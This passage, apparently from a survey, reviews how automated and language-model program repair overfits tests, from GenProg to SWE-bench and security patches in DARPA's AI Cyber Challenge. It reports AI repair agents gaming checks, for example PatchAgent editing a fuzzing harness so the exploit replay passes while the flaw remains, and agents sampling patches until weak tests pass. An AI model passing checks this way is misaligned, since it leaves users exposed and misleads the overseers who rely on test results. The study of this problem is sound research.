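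Repair programs for Java also overfit. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Together with a third tool, Nopol, they patched 47 bugs, 9 of them correctly, according to *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018).

### Tests the repair tool never sees

Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch individually. Smith and colleagues, who included Le Goues from the GenProg project, wanted a measurement that did not depend on a reviewer, so they borrowed a method from machine learning. Researchers in that field train a model on one set of data and evaluate it on another, because a model can overfit, meaning that it fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. Smith and colleagues gave the repair tool one set of tests and scored the finished patch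 on a second set.

Measuring overfitting this way requires programs with two thorough, independent test suites. The researchers found such programs in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, where students had submitted 998 distinct buggy versions of six small programs. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment text. The researchers made the other with KLEE, a tool that generates tests to cover every branch of a reference solution. They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) 62,240 times each, using the instructor's tests to guide the repair. GenProg found a patch in 26% of its runs and TrpAutoRepair in 31%.

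Each of these patches necessarily passed all the tests that guided it, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the KLEE tests. Giving a tool more of the instructor's tests was loosely associated with better results on the KLEE tests. The patches did much worse when the suites were swapped, with KLEE's tests guiding the repair and the instructor's tests used for evaluation, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the reference program.

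The tools did the most harm to programs that were nearly correct. If a program passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Mature software is usually in that state, with thousands of passing tests and one new bug. But these programs were homework exercises whose instructor-written versions were 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about large projects.

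The students overfitted too. After each submission they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not which ones, and many of their fixes failed held-out tests. Neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did.

### Solving for a patch instead of guessing

GenProg makes random edits, so a method that constructs patches more deliberately might avoid overfitting. Semantics-based repair works out what value the faulty expression should have had and then constructs an expression with that value. Angelix, a leading tool of this kind, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown. It uses symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols instead of concrete numbers, to find the values of the unknown that would make the tests pass. A constraint solver then builds an expression that produces those values.

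The values still come from the tests. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which $x=1$, $y=2$ and the expression must equal 1. Both `y - x` and `x` satisfy this. If the next input is $x=1$, $y=5$, the first expression gives 4 and the second gives 1, and the test doesn't determine which is right. Angelix prefers whichever candidate is closer to the original code, so if the programmer had written `x - y`, it would choose `y - x`, a sensible guess that the test does not support.

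Le and colleagues tested Angelix and several related methods on the student programs and on Codeflaws, a set of programs from online contests. Each contest program comes with one set of tests for the contestants and another for the judges. These methods produced some good repairs, but they overfitted as well. One likely cause is that their solvers return the first solution that fits without considering others.

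### Why the wrong patch usually comes first

All of these tools accept a passing patch early, so the result depends on how many wrong patches would also pass. Long and Rinard (2016) counted them in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*. They used SPR and a related system called Prophet, which apply a fixed set of edits to the most suspicious statements. SPR tries candidates in a hand-written order, while Prophet ranks them with a statistical model trained on successful human patches. They tested both systems on GenProg's benchmark without its 36 deliberate changes, which left 69 bugs in eight programs. They ran each system for up to 12 hours on each bug and recorded every patch that passed, not only the first. The experiments took more than 9,000 hours of processor time.

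For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces Long and Rinard tried contained a correct patch. Of the other 24 bugs, 15 had at most one correct patch, and none had more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. With SPR's standard settings, only 8 of the 2,558 plausible patches for programs other than the PHP interpreter were correct. For PHP, 15 of 197 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the set. For three of the PHP bugs, the tests eliminated every candidate except the correct ones.

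SPR's rules show where the wrong patches come from. One of its edits inserts a conditional `return`. In the standard version, the condition uses `==` or `!=` to compare a variable with a value it took during a failing test. In the echo server, the failing input sets `len` to 300, so SPR's edits include `if (len == 300)` followed by a `return`, which has the same form as patch B. They do not include patch A, which needs `>` and the number 256.

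Suppose a search tries candidates in random order, and the ones that would pass consist of $c$ correct patches and $w$ wrong ones. The chance that a correct patch comes first is

$$\frac{c}{c+w}.$$

If 8 of 2,558 passing patches are correct and each is equally likely to be found first, the first passing patch has a 0.3% chance of being correct. Suppose a tool can generate $c$ correct and $w$ wrong passing patches, and new kinds of edit add $\Delta c$ correct and $\Delta w$ wrong ones. The chance rises only if $\Delta c/\Delta w$ is greater than $c/w$. New edits can therefore make more bugs fixable and still make the first passing patch less likely to be correct.

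Prophet does not search in random order and does much better than 0.3%, but it shows the same effect. The table sums the PHP and non-PHP results for four of its sixteen settings and covers the bugs with a correct patch in the search space.

| Prophet's search space | Bugs with a correct patch in it | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | Nothing found in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
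| 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, more kinds of condition | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, more conditions and replacement expressions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The extra conditions in the second row added no correct patches for bugs that lacked one in the first. They did add wrong patches that pass the tests, and Prophet produced wrong patches for four bugs it had repaired correctly. With 2,000 statements, the search also starts running out of time. The largest space contains correct patches for five more bugs than the smallest, but Prophet repairs nine fewer.

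Prophet and SPR rank candidate patches using information from outside the project's tests. Long and Rinard credit that information for the correct repairs the two systems do find, and they conclude that a repair system needs such information to fix any but the most trivial bugs.

### Early remedies

A repair tool can reject every candidate that only removes a statement or adds an early return. This rule would have removed 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, but it would also have removed correct ones. Kali fixed three bugs correctly by removing functionality, including both of the bugs that GenProg fixed correctly. The rule also doesn't stop patches like B, which adds a line and deletes none. When the rule rejects a candidate, the search moves on to the next one that passes the tests, and where wrong patches outnumber right ones by hundreds to one, that candidate is probably wrong too.

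Smith and colleagues tried two other ways to reduce overfitting on the student programs. GenProg can remove unneeded edits from a patch, which earlier work had found helpful, but this made no difference in their experiments. Combining several patches for the same bug helped slightly.

Generating more tests could reduce overfitting, but each generated test needs an expected output. Tools such as EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, get this output by running the current program. This works for inputs that the program handles correctly, but for inputs that trigger the bug, the tool records the buggy output as the expected one. Yu, Martinez and colleagues tried to filter out such tests with a method called UnsatGuided. It turns each new test into a constraint on the patch and discards the test if the constraint contradicts those from the hand-written suite. They applied it to Nopol, which repairs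 faulty conditions in Java programs, on 224 bugs from Defects4J.

An early version of this work, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), reported that the generated tests often changed the patch but were not effective at turning wrong patches into right ones. The 2018 paper explains why by distinguishing two faults a patch can have, breaking inputs that used to work and leaving some of the buggy inputs unrepaired. Generated tests reduced the damage to working inputs for 16 of 19 bugs and in some cases led Nopol to a correct patch it had not found before, but they hardly helped with incomplete repairs.

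The echo server shows why. If a generator sends 200 bytes to the original server and records the reply, the resulting test would catch patch C, which never replies. If it sends 301 bytes, the original server overflows its buffer, so the generator has no correct behaviour to record and produces no test that would catch patch B.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues report that Xin and Reiss generated inputs on which the patched program behaves differently and asked a person for the correct output. Opad, another 2017 system, used fuzzing to reject patches that caused crashes or memory errors. This method doesn't require expected outputs, but it misses patches that compute the wrong result without causing either kind of failure.

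### Do language models overfit less?

There is good reason to expect language models to overfit less than GenProg. GenProg makes random edits and keeps those that do well on one project's tests, so whatever is right about the final patch has to come from those tests. A language model has been trained on a large amount of other people's code and usually receives a written description of the problem. Both can guide it toward what the developers wanted, even without access to the tests' assertions. Prophet's ranking, learned from human patches, was an early and much smaller version of the same idea.

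Some benchmarks also hide the tests. SWE-bench, for example, gives a tool a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 Python projects, together with the code as it stood at the time, and asks for a patch. It then runs tests that the tool has not seen. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, note that the studies of classical tools gave those tools the tests, so their conclusions may not apply here. This does not imply that models overfit less. The argument is also limited because many coding agents write their own tests and revise the patch until it passes them, which, as Wu and colleagues observe, makes test results part of how the patch is selected.

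Wang, Pradel and Liu then checked how many patches that pass the tests are wrong. They used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks left after OpenAI hired 93 developers to weed out tasks with unfair tests. They took 877 plausible patches from three tools of the time: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from Learn-by-Interact and 265 from OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed. The researchers excluded coding-style tests and reran failures 20 times to rule out tests that fail at random.

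They then used a tool they named PatchDiff to look for behaviour that no existing test covers. It finds functions that the patch affects and that the project's tests call directly. For up to ten of these, it uses a language model (GPT-4o mini) to write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the repair tool's patch, or the other way round. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards the unreliable ones. Running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour is called differential testing. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

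A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, Python could not save a matplotlib figure to disk. The tool's patch and the developers' patch both fixed that, but in the reloaded figure, one left an internal reference to the window empty and the other kept it available, and nobody had written down which behavior was right.

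One of the incorrect patches, for the algebra library SymPy, repeats the pattern of the GenProg era. SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in a mode that postpones calculation, the check also rejected ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. CodeStory's patch turned the check off whenever that mode was on, which allowed ordinary points again but also allowed imaginary ones.

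From these counts the researchers estimate that about 11% of the plausible patches are wrong. The calculation applies the sample's error rate to all 260 flagged patches and adds the 23 that failed the developers' tests without being flagged:

$$\frac{\frac{22}{77}\cdot 260+23}{877}\approx 11\%.$$

The estimate treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same formula would give 31%. Neither figure includes errors in the patches for which PatchDiff found no difference.

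Even 31% is far below the 95% of GenProg's plausible patches that were wrong, which fits the idea that language models overfit less. But the SWE-bench tools were evaluated on different bugs, in another language and with other tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A model's training data may also have included the developers' fix, a problem that Wu and colleagues distinguish from overfitting. That could make its patches look better without making it better at repairing unfamiliar code.

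The mistakes also differ in kind from GenProg's, whose wrong patches mostly removed functionality. In the PatchDiff sample, 21 of the 77 patches differed from the developers' by making extra changes, and only 4 by leaving changes out. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches.

A tool that samples many patches from a model and keeps the first one that passes the tests faces the same problem as Prophet with a large search space. Wu and colleagues point out that drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a valid fix, but also of finding a patch that exploits a weak test. As with the basic check, the results are worst on hard bugs.

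Suppose each attempt at a hard bug has a 1% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. A single attempt will usually fail the tests. If the tool keeps trying until a patch passes, it will almost always deliver one, and that patch will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

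## Patches that block one exploit and leave the flaw

The incomplete security patches that language models write usually look much more reasonable than patch B in the echo server, which is obviously wrong. They add a bounds check, reset a pointer or cap a loop, and the PoV stops working, but the defect remains and other inputs can still reach it.

Let $W$ be the set of inputs that trigger the flaw in the original program, $x_0\in W$ the PoV, and $G\subseteq W$ the triggering inputs that the patch makes harmless. The replay passes if $x_0\in G$. The patch removes the flaw only if $G=W$, and an attacker can use any input in $W\setminus G$. For patch B, $G$ covers a single packet length. A patch that checks for a more general condition than the PoV has a larger $G$, but how much of $W$ it covers depends on where the check is in the program and exactly what it checks.

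### Symptom and root cause

The root cause may lie in a function that returned long before the crash. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, the fix changed a function on the crash stack in only about 60% of cases.

One of their own cases comes from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language that compiles scripts to bytecode and runs them on a virtual machine. For the script `~(:regex or 1*1)`, the compiler first sets the target of a jump. An optimisation then replaces a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one without updating the jump, which now lands in the middle of an instruction. The virtual machine interprets a byte of data as a command and reads past the end of a table of constants. AddressSanitizer reports the overflow in the virtual machine, although the defect is in the compiler.

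Wang and colleagues' repair agent, Kumushi, patched the virtual machine to check the index before reading the table. This stops the PoV, but the compiler still produces misaligned jumps, and another script could make the machine misread another instruction. Codex wrote a small tool to print the bytecode, noticed that it had shifted by one byte, and added a missing condition to the compiler.

The two agents did the opposite in libxml2, a library for reading XML. When its parser fails to enlarge its buffer, it abandons the input and points its input cursor at an empty one-byte string. A function that parses names may then subtract one from the cursor, moving it before the start of the string, and the function's caller crashes when it reads from there. Codex made the name-parsing function return early if the parser was already in its end-of-input state. The cursor still goes out of bounds if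 the parser halts and reaches the subtraction before that state changes. Kumushi edited the same few lines but changed the subtraction itself, so the cursor can never move back past the start of the buffer, whatever state the parser is in.

In a third case, Codex identified the right check but didn't implement it. The audio library libsndfile decodes some compressed sound files in blocks, and its decoding loop assumes that each block holds a whole number of fixed-size groups. A malformed file can declare a block size that breaks this assumption, which makes the loop write past the end of its buffer. While exploring the code, Codex noted that the program should check the block size for divisibility. After reading more of the library, it put bounds checks around the individual writes instead. The malformed block size remains in the program, where other code may still use it.

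Wang and colleagues call a patch a root-cause fix if it repairs the underlying defect, and a symptom fix if it only prevents or reduces the crash. Their reviewers labelled 305 patches by the two agents, both running GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Every patch had passed the basic check and stopped the variants of the PoV that a fuzzer found in twelve hours. The reviewers judged 57 of them (19%) to be symptom fixes. The most common kind, with 20 patches, added a guard at the crash site. Another 12 also changed code at or near the crash site, either by adding a guard further downstream or by blocking the specific trigger. Another 16 hid or tolerated a corrupt value without changing the code that produced it.

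The line between symptom and root cause is partly a matter of judgement. Any two reviewers agreed on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's, and some of that agreement would be chance, since most patches were root-cause fixes. A symptom fix is also not necessarily exploitable. The reviewers judged from the code that related paths might still be vulnerable, but they did not have to produce an input that proved it. Some of the 57 may be safe in practice until somebody changes the surrounding code, but they are at least fragile. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes a 1Password study in which more than a third of the otherwise successful patches were also fragile.

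### The AI Cyber Challenge and its patch review

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested automatic repair on a much larger scale. Seven systems, chosen in a semifinal with 42 teams, ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. They searched real C and Java projects, including curl, Wireshark and systemd, for flaws that the organisers had planted. Most of these flaws were new, handwritten in the style of old ones, so a model could not have seen the fix in its training data. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

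Those totals come from automatic scoring. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later examined how far automatic checks can be trusted on the same 63 flaws. To gauge how difficult each flaw was, they gave all of them to two simpler agents: Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent specialised in security patches. Both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The task was easier than in the contest because each agent received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, so it did not have to find the flaw. Each agent ran three times on each flaw. Two reviewers then independently examined by hand the patches that passed the basic check.

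The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 results for Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (46%). These figures appear to count flaws, not individual patches, because subtracting the rejections leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of flaws that the study lists as correctly patched by each agent. A flaw counted as correctly patched if one of three runs produced a good patch, so the share of individual patches that were wrong is probably higher. The runs cost $341 in model fees, and reviewing the results took two person-weeks.

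Zhang, Park and colleagues sort the rejected patches into five categories, without saying how many fall into each.

**Wrong root cause.** Several planted flaws in the Java library PDFBox made the program loop forever. A common mistake was to insert a fixed limit on the number of iterations. A simplified version in C looks like this:

```c
while (pos < end) {
    if (++count > 10000) break;     /* the patch */
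    pos += record_length(pos);      /* a length of 0 never advances pos */
}
```

The PoV is a file with a record of length 0, and the patched program finishes quickly on it because the loop now stops after 10,000 iterations. But if the program runs this loop once per page, a file with 10,000 such pages still takes 100 million iterations. The patched program also loses the last record of a valid file with 10,001 records. The right patch rejects records of length 0. Infinite loops were particularly hard to fix, partly because a timeout gives hardly any information about where the problem is. Four of the seven Java flaws that neither of the two agents nor any finalist patched validly were infinite loops.

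**Incomplete fix.** One planted flaw in systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, was a double free, meaning that the program releases the same block of memory twice. This can corrupt the allocator's records and may let an attacker take control. Resetting the pointer after the first release prevents it, because releasing an empty pointer does nothing in C. The agents did this at the place that called the faulty memory function, not inside the function. A small example shows why that matters:

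```c
void buf_free(struct buf *b)   { free(b->data); }   /* never resets b->data */

void on_close(struct buf *b)   { buf_free(b); b->data = NULL; }   /* patched */
void on_timeout(struct buf *b) { buf_free(b); }
```

Suppose the PoV closes a connection and then lets it time out. With the patch, `on_close` resets the pointer, so the timeout's later call to `buf_free` is harmless. If the attacker lets the connection time out first and then closes it, the program still frees the memory twice. Resetting the pointer inside `buf_free` fixes both orders and protects any callers added later.

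A patch can also fix only one of two copies of the code. The networking library Mongoose has separate source files and one large file that combines them. The compiler uses markers in the combined file to trace each line to its original file, so the sanitizer's reports name the originals. The agents patched the originals and missed the combined file. In PDFBox, some patches restricted what an XML parser could fetch from other files and addresses but left out a critical setting.

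**Functionality deviation.** The Java library Commons Compress had a flaw that let an archive use a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to write outside the folder it was being unpacked into. One patch converted relative links to absolute ones during unpacking, when it should only have checked where they led.

Another patch for the systemd double free deleted one of the calls that release the memory. The program no longer frees the block twice, but it now leaks memory.

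Some patches for Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, failed because they were written without enough domain knowledge. A network packet often includes a field for its own length, and a program may also know the real length from how much data arrived. These patches checked bounds against the length in the packet, which gives no protection if the attacker can write any number there.

The categories overlap, and the systemd flaw appears in three of them. It can also mislead an automatic check because it causes a crash only on the second execution of the PoV. The organisers run each PoV 100 times by default, but a script that ran it once would accept an empty patch. Some finalists' systems discarded valid PoVs for this reason.

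A patch can also fix more than the flaw its PoV triggers. The proxy program shadowsocks had five planted overflows in one large JSON-reading function, all with the same pattern on different lines. A guard on one line would have left the other four open. Three finalists' systems recognised the pattern and also patched overflows for which they had no PoV. The basic check would have given a single-line patch the same score as these broader patches.

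### The finalists' own patches

The competition's organisers also measured patch accuracy by replaying every team's PoVs for a flaw against each patch meant to fix it. The table gives the results for all seven finalists.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
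| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 60 | 23.3% |

Of the 202 counted patches, 99 were accurate. The scoring rule also counted a surplus patch for an already repaired flaw as inaccurate, so the other 103 did not necessarily all leave a flaw in place. Zhang, Park and colleagues trace the low figures for Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. They think the way these systems worked probably caused the bursts, for example by generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

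Shellphish submitted few patches and filtered them strictly, including with a five-minute fuzzing run on the patched program. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute its 100% partly to that filter and partly to which flaws it happened to patch, and do not conclude that it had solved the problem. The table counts a patch as accurate if it survived all the known PoVs, so a guard that blocked every one of them would count even if the root cause remained. The table's accuracy figures are therefore not comparable with the reviewers' 38% and 46% rejection rates.

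The finalists did repair 16 flaws that neither simpler agent could fix, including the systemd double free. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several PoVs, fuzz it briefly, or have a language model criticise it.

### When the PoV replay is the only check

Without usable regression tests, a repair tool can check a patch only against the PoV. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) audited patches accepted on that basis in *CodeMechanic*, comparing three tools on 101 buffer overflows from ARVO, a collection of reproducible bugs found by OSS-Fuzz. All three tools ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from June 2025, with up to five attempts per bug. Two, PatchAgent and San2Patch, can edit the program freely.

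The third, CodeMechanic itself, writes guards at the crash site on purpose. It works out which pointer went out of bounds and where its buffer begins and ends, then inserts a check immediately before the dangerous access:

$$\text{ptr} < \text{begin}\quad\text{or}\quad \text{ptr}+\text{sizeof}(*\text{ptr}) > \text{end}\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{exit}$$

If the check fails, the program stops. In the echo server, a 300-byte packet would still take the service down, but it could no longer overwrite the return address. Zheng and colleagues present the check as a temporary measure that gives developers time to find the root cause.

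They then read all 132 patches that had passed the replay and compared them with the developers' fixes. A patch in the best category behaves exactly like the developers' fix, possibly with some harmless extra checks. A patch with a "correct boundary" stops the reported access but leaves other problems that the developers' fix covered. Some of these patches also have a "silent error", meaning they discard or truncate malformed input and continue without reporting it. An incorrect patch stops the PoV but breaks something the program is supposed to do. The table combines the boundary patches with and without silent errors.

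| Tool | Passed the replay | Same behaviour as the developers' fix | Stops the reported access only | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| Total | 132 | 26 | 48 | 58 |

Only a fifth of the accepted patches matched the developers' fix, and 44% were incorrect. The 48 patches in the middle column are the hardest to classify. Zheng and colleagues count them as correct, which is sensible if they are meant as stopgaps. Under the stricter definition of a correct patch, many would be incomplete fixes, though some may have repaired the reported flaw and missed only a neighbouring one.

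One of the incorrect patches, by PatchAgent, was for a video decoder that wrote past the end of a buffer. The agent decided that the fault was in the fuzzing harness and changed how the harness allocates memory. The PoV stopped working, but the library itself was as vulnerable as before. In a training setup, restoring the original harness before each replay would remove this loophole.

CodeMechanic copied a memory address from the debugger into one of its guards. The guard compared the end of the buffer with the constant `0x61d00000d1f0`, which is meaningful only for that run. On another run the buffer may be elsewhere, and the overflow may still happen. Like patch B, this guard depends on a detail of one execution. Another CodeMechanic guard required a pointer to be smaller than itself, so the program exited every time it reached that line.

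The audit is limited to buffer overflows, and Zheng and colleagues judged their own tool alongside its competitors. PatchAgent and San2Patch might also have done better with regression tests to guide them. These could have exposed some of the incorrect patches, though they would have been less useful against the incomplete ones.

### Incomplete fixes in released software

LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect their systems to AI models, had a serious flaw in versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, registered as CVE-2026-42271. Action1's *CVE-2026-42271* explains that LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to external tools accepted a complete configuration from the user and ran whatever command it contained. Any user with a valid key, even one with few privileges, could therefore run commands on the machine hosting LiteLLM. The developer, BerriAI, released a patch.

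Researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a vulnerability in LiteLLM and later found that they could still exploit it after the update. According to the Swedish news site etn.se, they bypassed the patch in less than a second (presumably the time the attack took to run, not to devise), and the project's version history showed that its developers had used AI to write the patch. TrendAI's explanation is that language models tend to start from common, well-documented fixes for a type of vulnerability, which may stop one attack but leave the underlying weakness.

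That explanation fits the patches in the AI Cyber Challenge, but the article does not describe how the bypass worked, so it is hard to tell whether the LiteLLM patch fixed only a symptom, missed a second route to the same code, or failed in some other way. The version history also can't show how much of the mistake was the model's, since people at BerriAI decided to release the patch.

TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet, of which 65% were still running a version older than the patch. The rest had been updated but were still not fully protected. Attackers were already trying to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials from TrendAI's decoy systems, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it among vulnerabilities under active attack. TrendAI recommends treating an AI-written security patch as a proposal and testing it against real attacks before release.

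Developers make the same mistake without AI, as studies cited by Wang and colleagues show. Like an agent, a developer usually starts with a crash report, which points to the crash site. Adding a guard there is quick and unlikely to break anything else, while fixing the root cause may mean changing code that much of the program depends on.

Incomplete human fixes also affect how researchers measure automatic ones. The CodeMechanic audit places a patch in its best category only if the patch behaves as the developers' fix does. If that fix was incomplete, a patch with the same gap would count as fully equivalent, while one that removed the root cause would not.

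## Patches that delete or change what the program does

Incomplete fixes stop too few inputs, but a patch can also stop too many. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that reach the flawed function, including the triggering inputs $W$. Patch C in the echo server makes all of $W$ harmless, but it also stops the ordinary packets, $E\setminus W$.

### Why deleting code is the cheapest fix

Removing code can stop an exploit with almost no understanding of the flaw. Suppose the PoV passes through ten functions between the harness and the crash. An early return in any of the ten prevents the crash, and so does deleting any of the calls that connect them. A correct repair usually has to change a particular condition in a particular function. A search that stops at the first passing patch will therefore often stop at a deletion. This helps explain how Kali, which could only remove functionality, kept up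 with GenProg.

In the basic check, only the regression tests can reveal that a patch deleted code, and a test does so only if it runs the deleted code and checks the result. More intensive fuzzing doesn't help, because a function that returns immediately won't crash.

Vulnerable code is less likely than other code to have such a test. Developers write tests for the behaviour they have in mind, usually with well-formed input, whereas many flaws lie in code that handles malformed or rare input. Thorough tests of that code might have exposed the flaw. Projects also differ widely in how much they test. Yu and colleagues list line and test counts for 20 C and C++ projects. The Python interpreter has 48,600 tests for about 746,000 lines, or one for every 15 lines. The data storage library HDF5 has about 600 for 1.3 million lines, and Wireshark has about 100 for 6.1 million, or roughly one for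 every 60,000. Test counts are a crude measure, since a single test can run a lot of code, but a patch that removed Wireshark's support for an obscure protocol would very probably pass.

The AI Cyber Challenge provided something close to a natural experiment on the effect of functional tests. After the final, Kim and colleagues reviewed the 42 patches their system had submitted. Of these, 28 were for flaws that the organisers had planted and designed functional tests for, and only one of the 28 was wrong. The other 14 were for flaws without such tests, some introduced by accident while the organisers were planting others and some real but previously unknown, and 10 of these patches were wrong. Kim and colleagues blame the missing tests. The numbers are small, but chance alone would hardly produce a gap that wide. The two groups of flaws may differ in other ways, though, and not every wrong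 patch deleted something.

Benchmarks with functionality tests for each flaw catch some of these patches. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 12 patches that passed the security tests but failed the functionality tests. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers software built around a language model, such as a chatbot that displays model-written HTML without cleaning it. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed repairs stopped the attack but broke legitimate behavior, and in 27.1% to 44.4%, part of the attack still worked. These percentages cover only failed repairs, so they don't measure how likely an accepted patch is to have broken something.

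The harm depends on how many users a change affects and how soon they notice it. Removing a feature, as patch C does, affects everyone who used it, and they will complain quickly. Patches that reject only some valid inputs do less damage, but their faults can stay hidden for much longer.

### Valid input that the program refuses

PHP's built-in function `range()` returns an array of values from a start to an end, so `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2, 3 and `range('a', 'c')` gives 'a', 'b', 'c'. The start and end may have different types. Since version 8.3, `range()` has followed a proposal, Banyard's *PHP RFC* (2023), under which `range(5, 'z')` still works but produces a warning that PHP has converted the letter to a number. In 2024 a user reported that `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter.

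PHP gives each type a code, with 4 for an integer, 5 for a float (a number that can have a fractional part) and 6 for a string. Simplified, the flawed code chooses between letters and numbers like this:

```c
if (start >= STRING || end >= STRING) {
    if (start + end < 2 * STRING)     /* at least one end is a number? */
        goto numbers;
    low  = first_byte(start_value);   /* both ends are strings */
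    high = first_byte(end_value);
    /* ... produce letters ... */
}
```

The inner test adds the codes of the two ends and takes a sum below 12 to mean that at least one end is a number. Two strings add up to 12, while a number and a string add up to 10 or 11. The test fails if either code is above 6. In the crashing call, the float has code 5 and `'0'` has code 7, so the sum is 12 and the test misses the float.

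Code 7 normally stands for an array, but the function most likely reuses it to mark a one-digit string, which could be either a character or a number. The surrounding code fits this reading, since it omits the conversion warning when the end value has code 7. Yu and colleagues describe the second value as an array, but `'0'` is not one, and PHP 8.3 rejects real arrays with an error.

| Call | Codes | Sum | Branch taken | Right branch |
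|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range('a', 'e')` | 6, 6 | 12 | letters | letters |
| `range(9, 'z')` | 4, 6 | 10 | numbers | numbers |
| `range(9, '0')` | 4, 7 | 11 | numbers | numbers |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 5, 7 | 12 | **letters** | numbers |

The letters branch treats each argument as the address of a string. When the argument is the float 9.9, the program interprets its bytes as an address and tries to read from there. This bug is called a type confusion.

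The developers changed one line, making the inner test `if (start < STRING || end < STRING)`, which checks directly whether either end is a number. For codes 4 to 7, the old and new tests give different results only when one end is a float (code 5) and the other is a one-digit string (code 7), so the fix affects only that pairing. `range(9.9, '0')` now returns ten floats, from 9.9 down to 0.9.

The repair tool's patch inserts eight lines just before the program reads the two strings, without changing the faulty check. These lines raise an error if either argument is not a string. On `range(9.9, '0')`, the script stops with the message that argument 1 must be a valid string. The program does not crash, so the replay passes. PHP's existing tests, about 18,700 in total, also pass.

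More regression tests wouldn't have caught this. The new error appears only when something other than a string reaches the letters branch, where the old program crashed. A test of such a call would have failed before the patch, so it couldn't be in $T_0$, which contains only tests that passed on the original code. Regression tests can protect behaviour that used to work, but this patch blocks behaviour that the program should have had and that the original version lacked.

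With their fix, the developers added a test that makes the same call as the PoV and compares the output with the ten expected numbers. The developers' patch passes this test and the tool's patch fails it.

### Wrong answers, leaks and dead code

A patch that returns a wrong value instead of an error can cause more trouble in the end, because the program appears to keep working and the user doesn't learn that something went wrong. In a Java project from the AI Cyber Challenge final, a malicious message made a JSON parser read outside an array, which raised an exception. The patch that Kim and colleagues' system wrote caught the exception in the function that called the parser and returned `null`, Java's value for "no object". The defect is still in the parser. Code that calls this function used to receive an exception and now receives `null`. If it treats `null` as an empty record, it may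 save that over real data.

Memory leaks, such as the one a patch introduced in systemd, take longer to show. Suppose a server leaks 4 kilobytes per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, it loses about 14 gigabytes an hour, so an attacker who can open connections can still bring it down. A two-second test won't detect the leak unless the sanitizer also reports leaks.

Some patches make existing code unreachable. PHP's XML code looked up a node, called a function that used it, and only then checked whether the node existed, with a separate branch for missing nodes. A missing node therefore crashed the program before the check. One repair tool added an early return for missing nodes before the call. This stopped the crash, but the developers' branch for missing nodes can never run. Moving the call inside the existing check would have fixed the crash and kept that branch reachable.

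The compiler can also remove a patch's check. The compiler project LLVM had an integer overflow in a calculation of memory ranges, where a start position plus a size could exceed the largest 64-bit number. A tool's patch computed the sum and then tested whether it was larger than the start. But signed overflow is undefined in C++, so a compiler may assume it never happens. If the size is positive, the sum must then be larger than the start, and the compiler may drop the test as redundant. The developers' fix used an LLVM function that reports overflow.

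### PVBench

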